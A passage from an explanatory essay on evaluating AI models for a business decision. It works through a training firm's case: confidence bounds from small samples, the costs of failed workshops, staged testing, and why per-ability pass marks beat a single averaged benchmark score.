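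The firm should reject the claim. Its best estimate is that the model would complete somewhat under three-quarters of such workshops alone. The evidence better supports a smaller claim, that the model can organise a workshop if a person checks the arrangements after every cancellation. Even this is uncertain, because 24 successes out of 24 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%, and those runs covered only six different workshops.

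The model's 92% in science did not affect the decision. The knowledge questions did, because they shifted attention from what the model knew to how it updated its plans. Averaging the model's scores on the questions, the altered problems, the simulation and the real workshops would have given 83.5%, which looks just short of a pass and doesn't show how the model handled cancellations.

### Is this worth the cost?

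Few customers have the resources to test every model like this, and many uses don't require it. For example, someone who asks a model to draft an email can check the draft by reading it. Testing is more worthwhile when a wrong decision would do more harm.

Suppose the firm runs 200 workshops a year, saves $2,000 on each one it hands to the model, and loses $15,000 on each failure. If professional organisers fail 10% of the time and the model fails 27.5% of the time, handing over all 200 would save $400,000 a year, but the extra failures would cost $525,000. A $40,000 assessment that prevented the handover would pay for itself within months.

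Running the tests in this order also saves money, because a model that fails the knowledge questions never reaches the simulation, and one that fails the simulation never organises a real workshop. Once the company knows the weak point, it can test that directly. Suppose it adds a check that compares all the arrangements after each cancellation. If the model handles three-quarters of cancellations correctly and nothing else goes wrong, it will succeed in 90% of workshops. Eleven correct responses in a row would show with 95% confidence that it handles at least three-quarters of cancellations, and each run could start from a simulation saved on the day before the cancellation. With complete workshops, it would take 29 successes in a row to show a success rate of at least 90% with the same confidence.

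### When a decision needs one number

Managers have to make yes-or-no decisions, and regulators have to classify models. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk. Developers of models that do have extra duties. Such a rule needs a clear threshold, and a written judgement can seem too easy to dispute.

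For a yes-or-no decision, the evaluator can set a pass mark for each required ability and say yes only if the model meets them all, without averaging unrelated tests. If the decision needs a number, the most useful one is an estimate of the outcome the decision-maker cares about, with a range. For the training firm, that outcome is the share of workshops that would fail.

Another firm could use the same estimate and decide differently. If a failed workshop costs it only $5,000, the extra failures would cost an average of $875 per workshop, less than the $2,000 it saves, so it should hand the work over. Neither firm could have worked out its decision from a science score of 92%.
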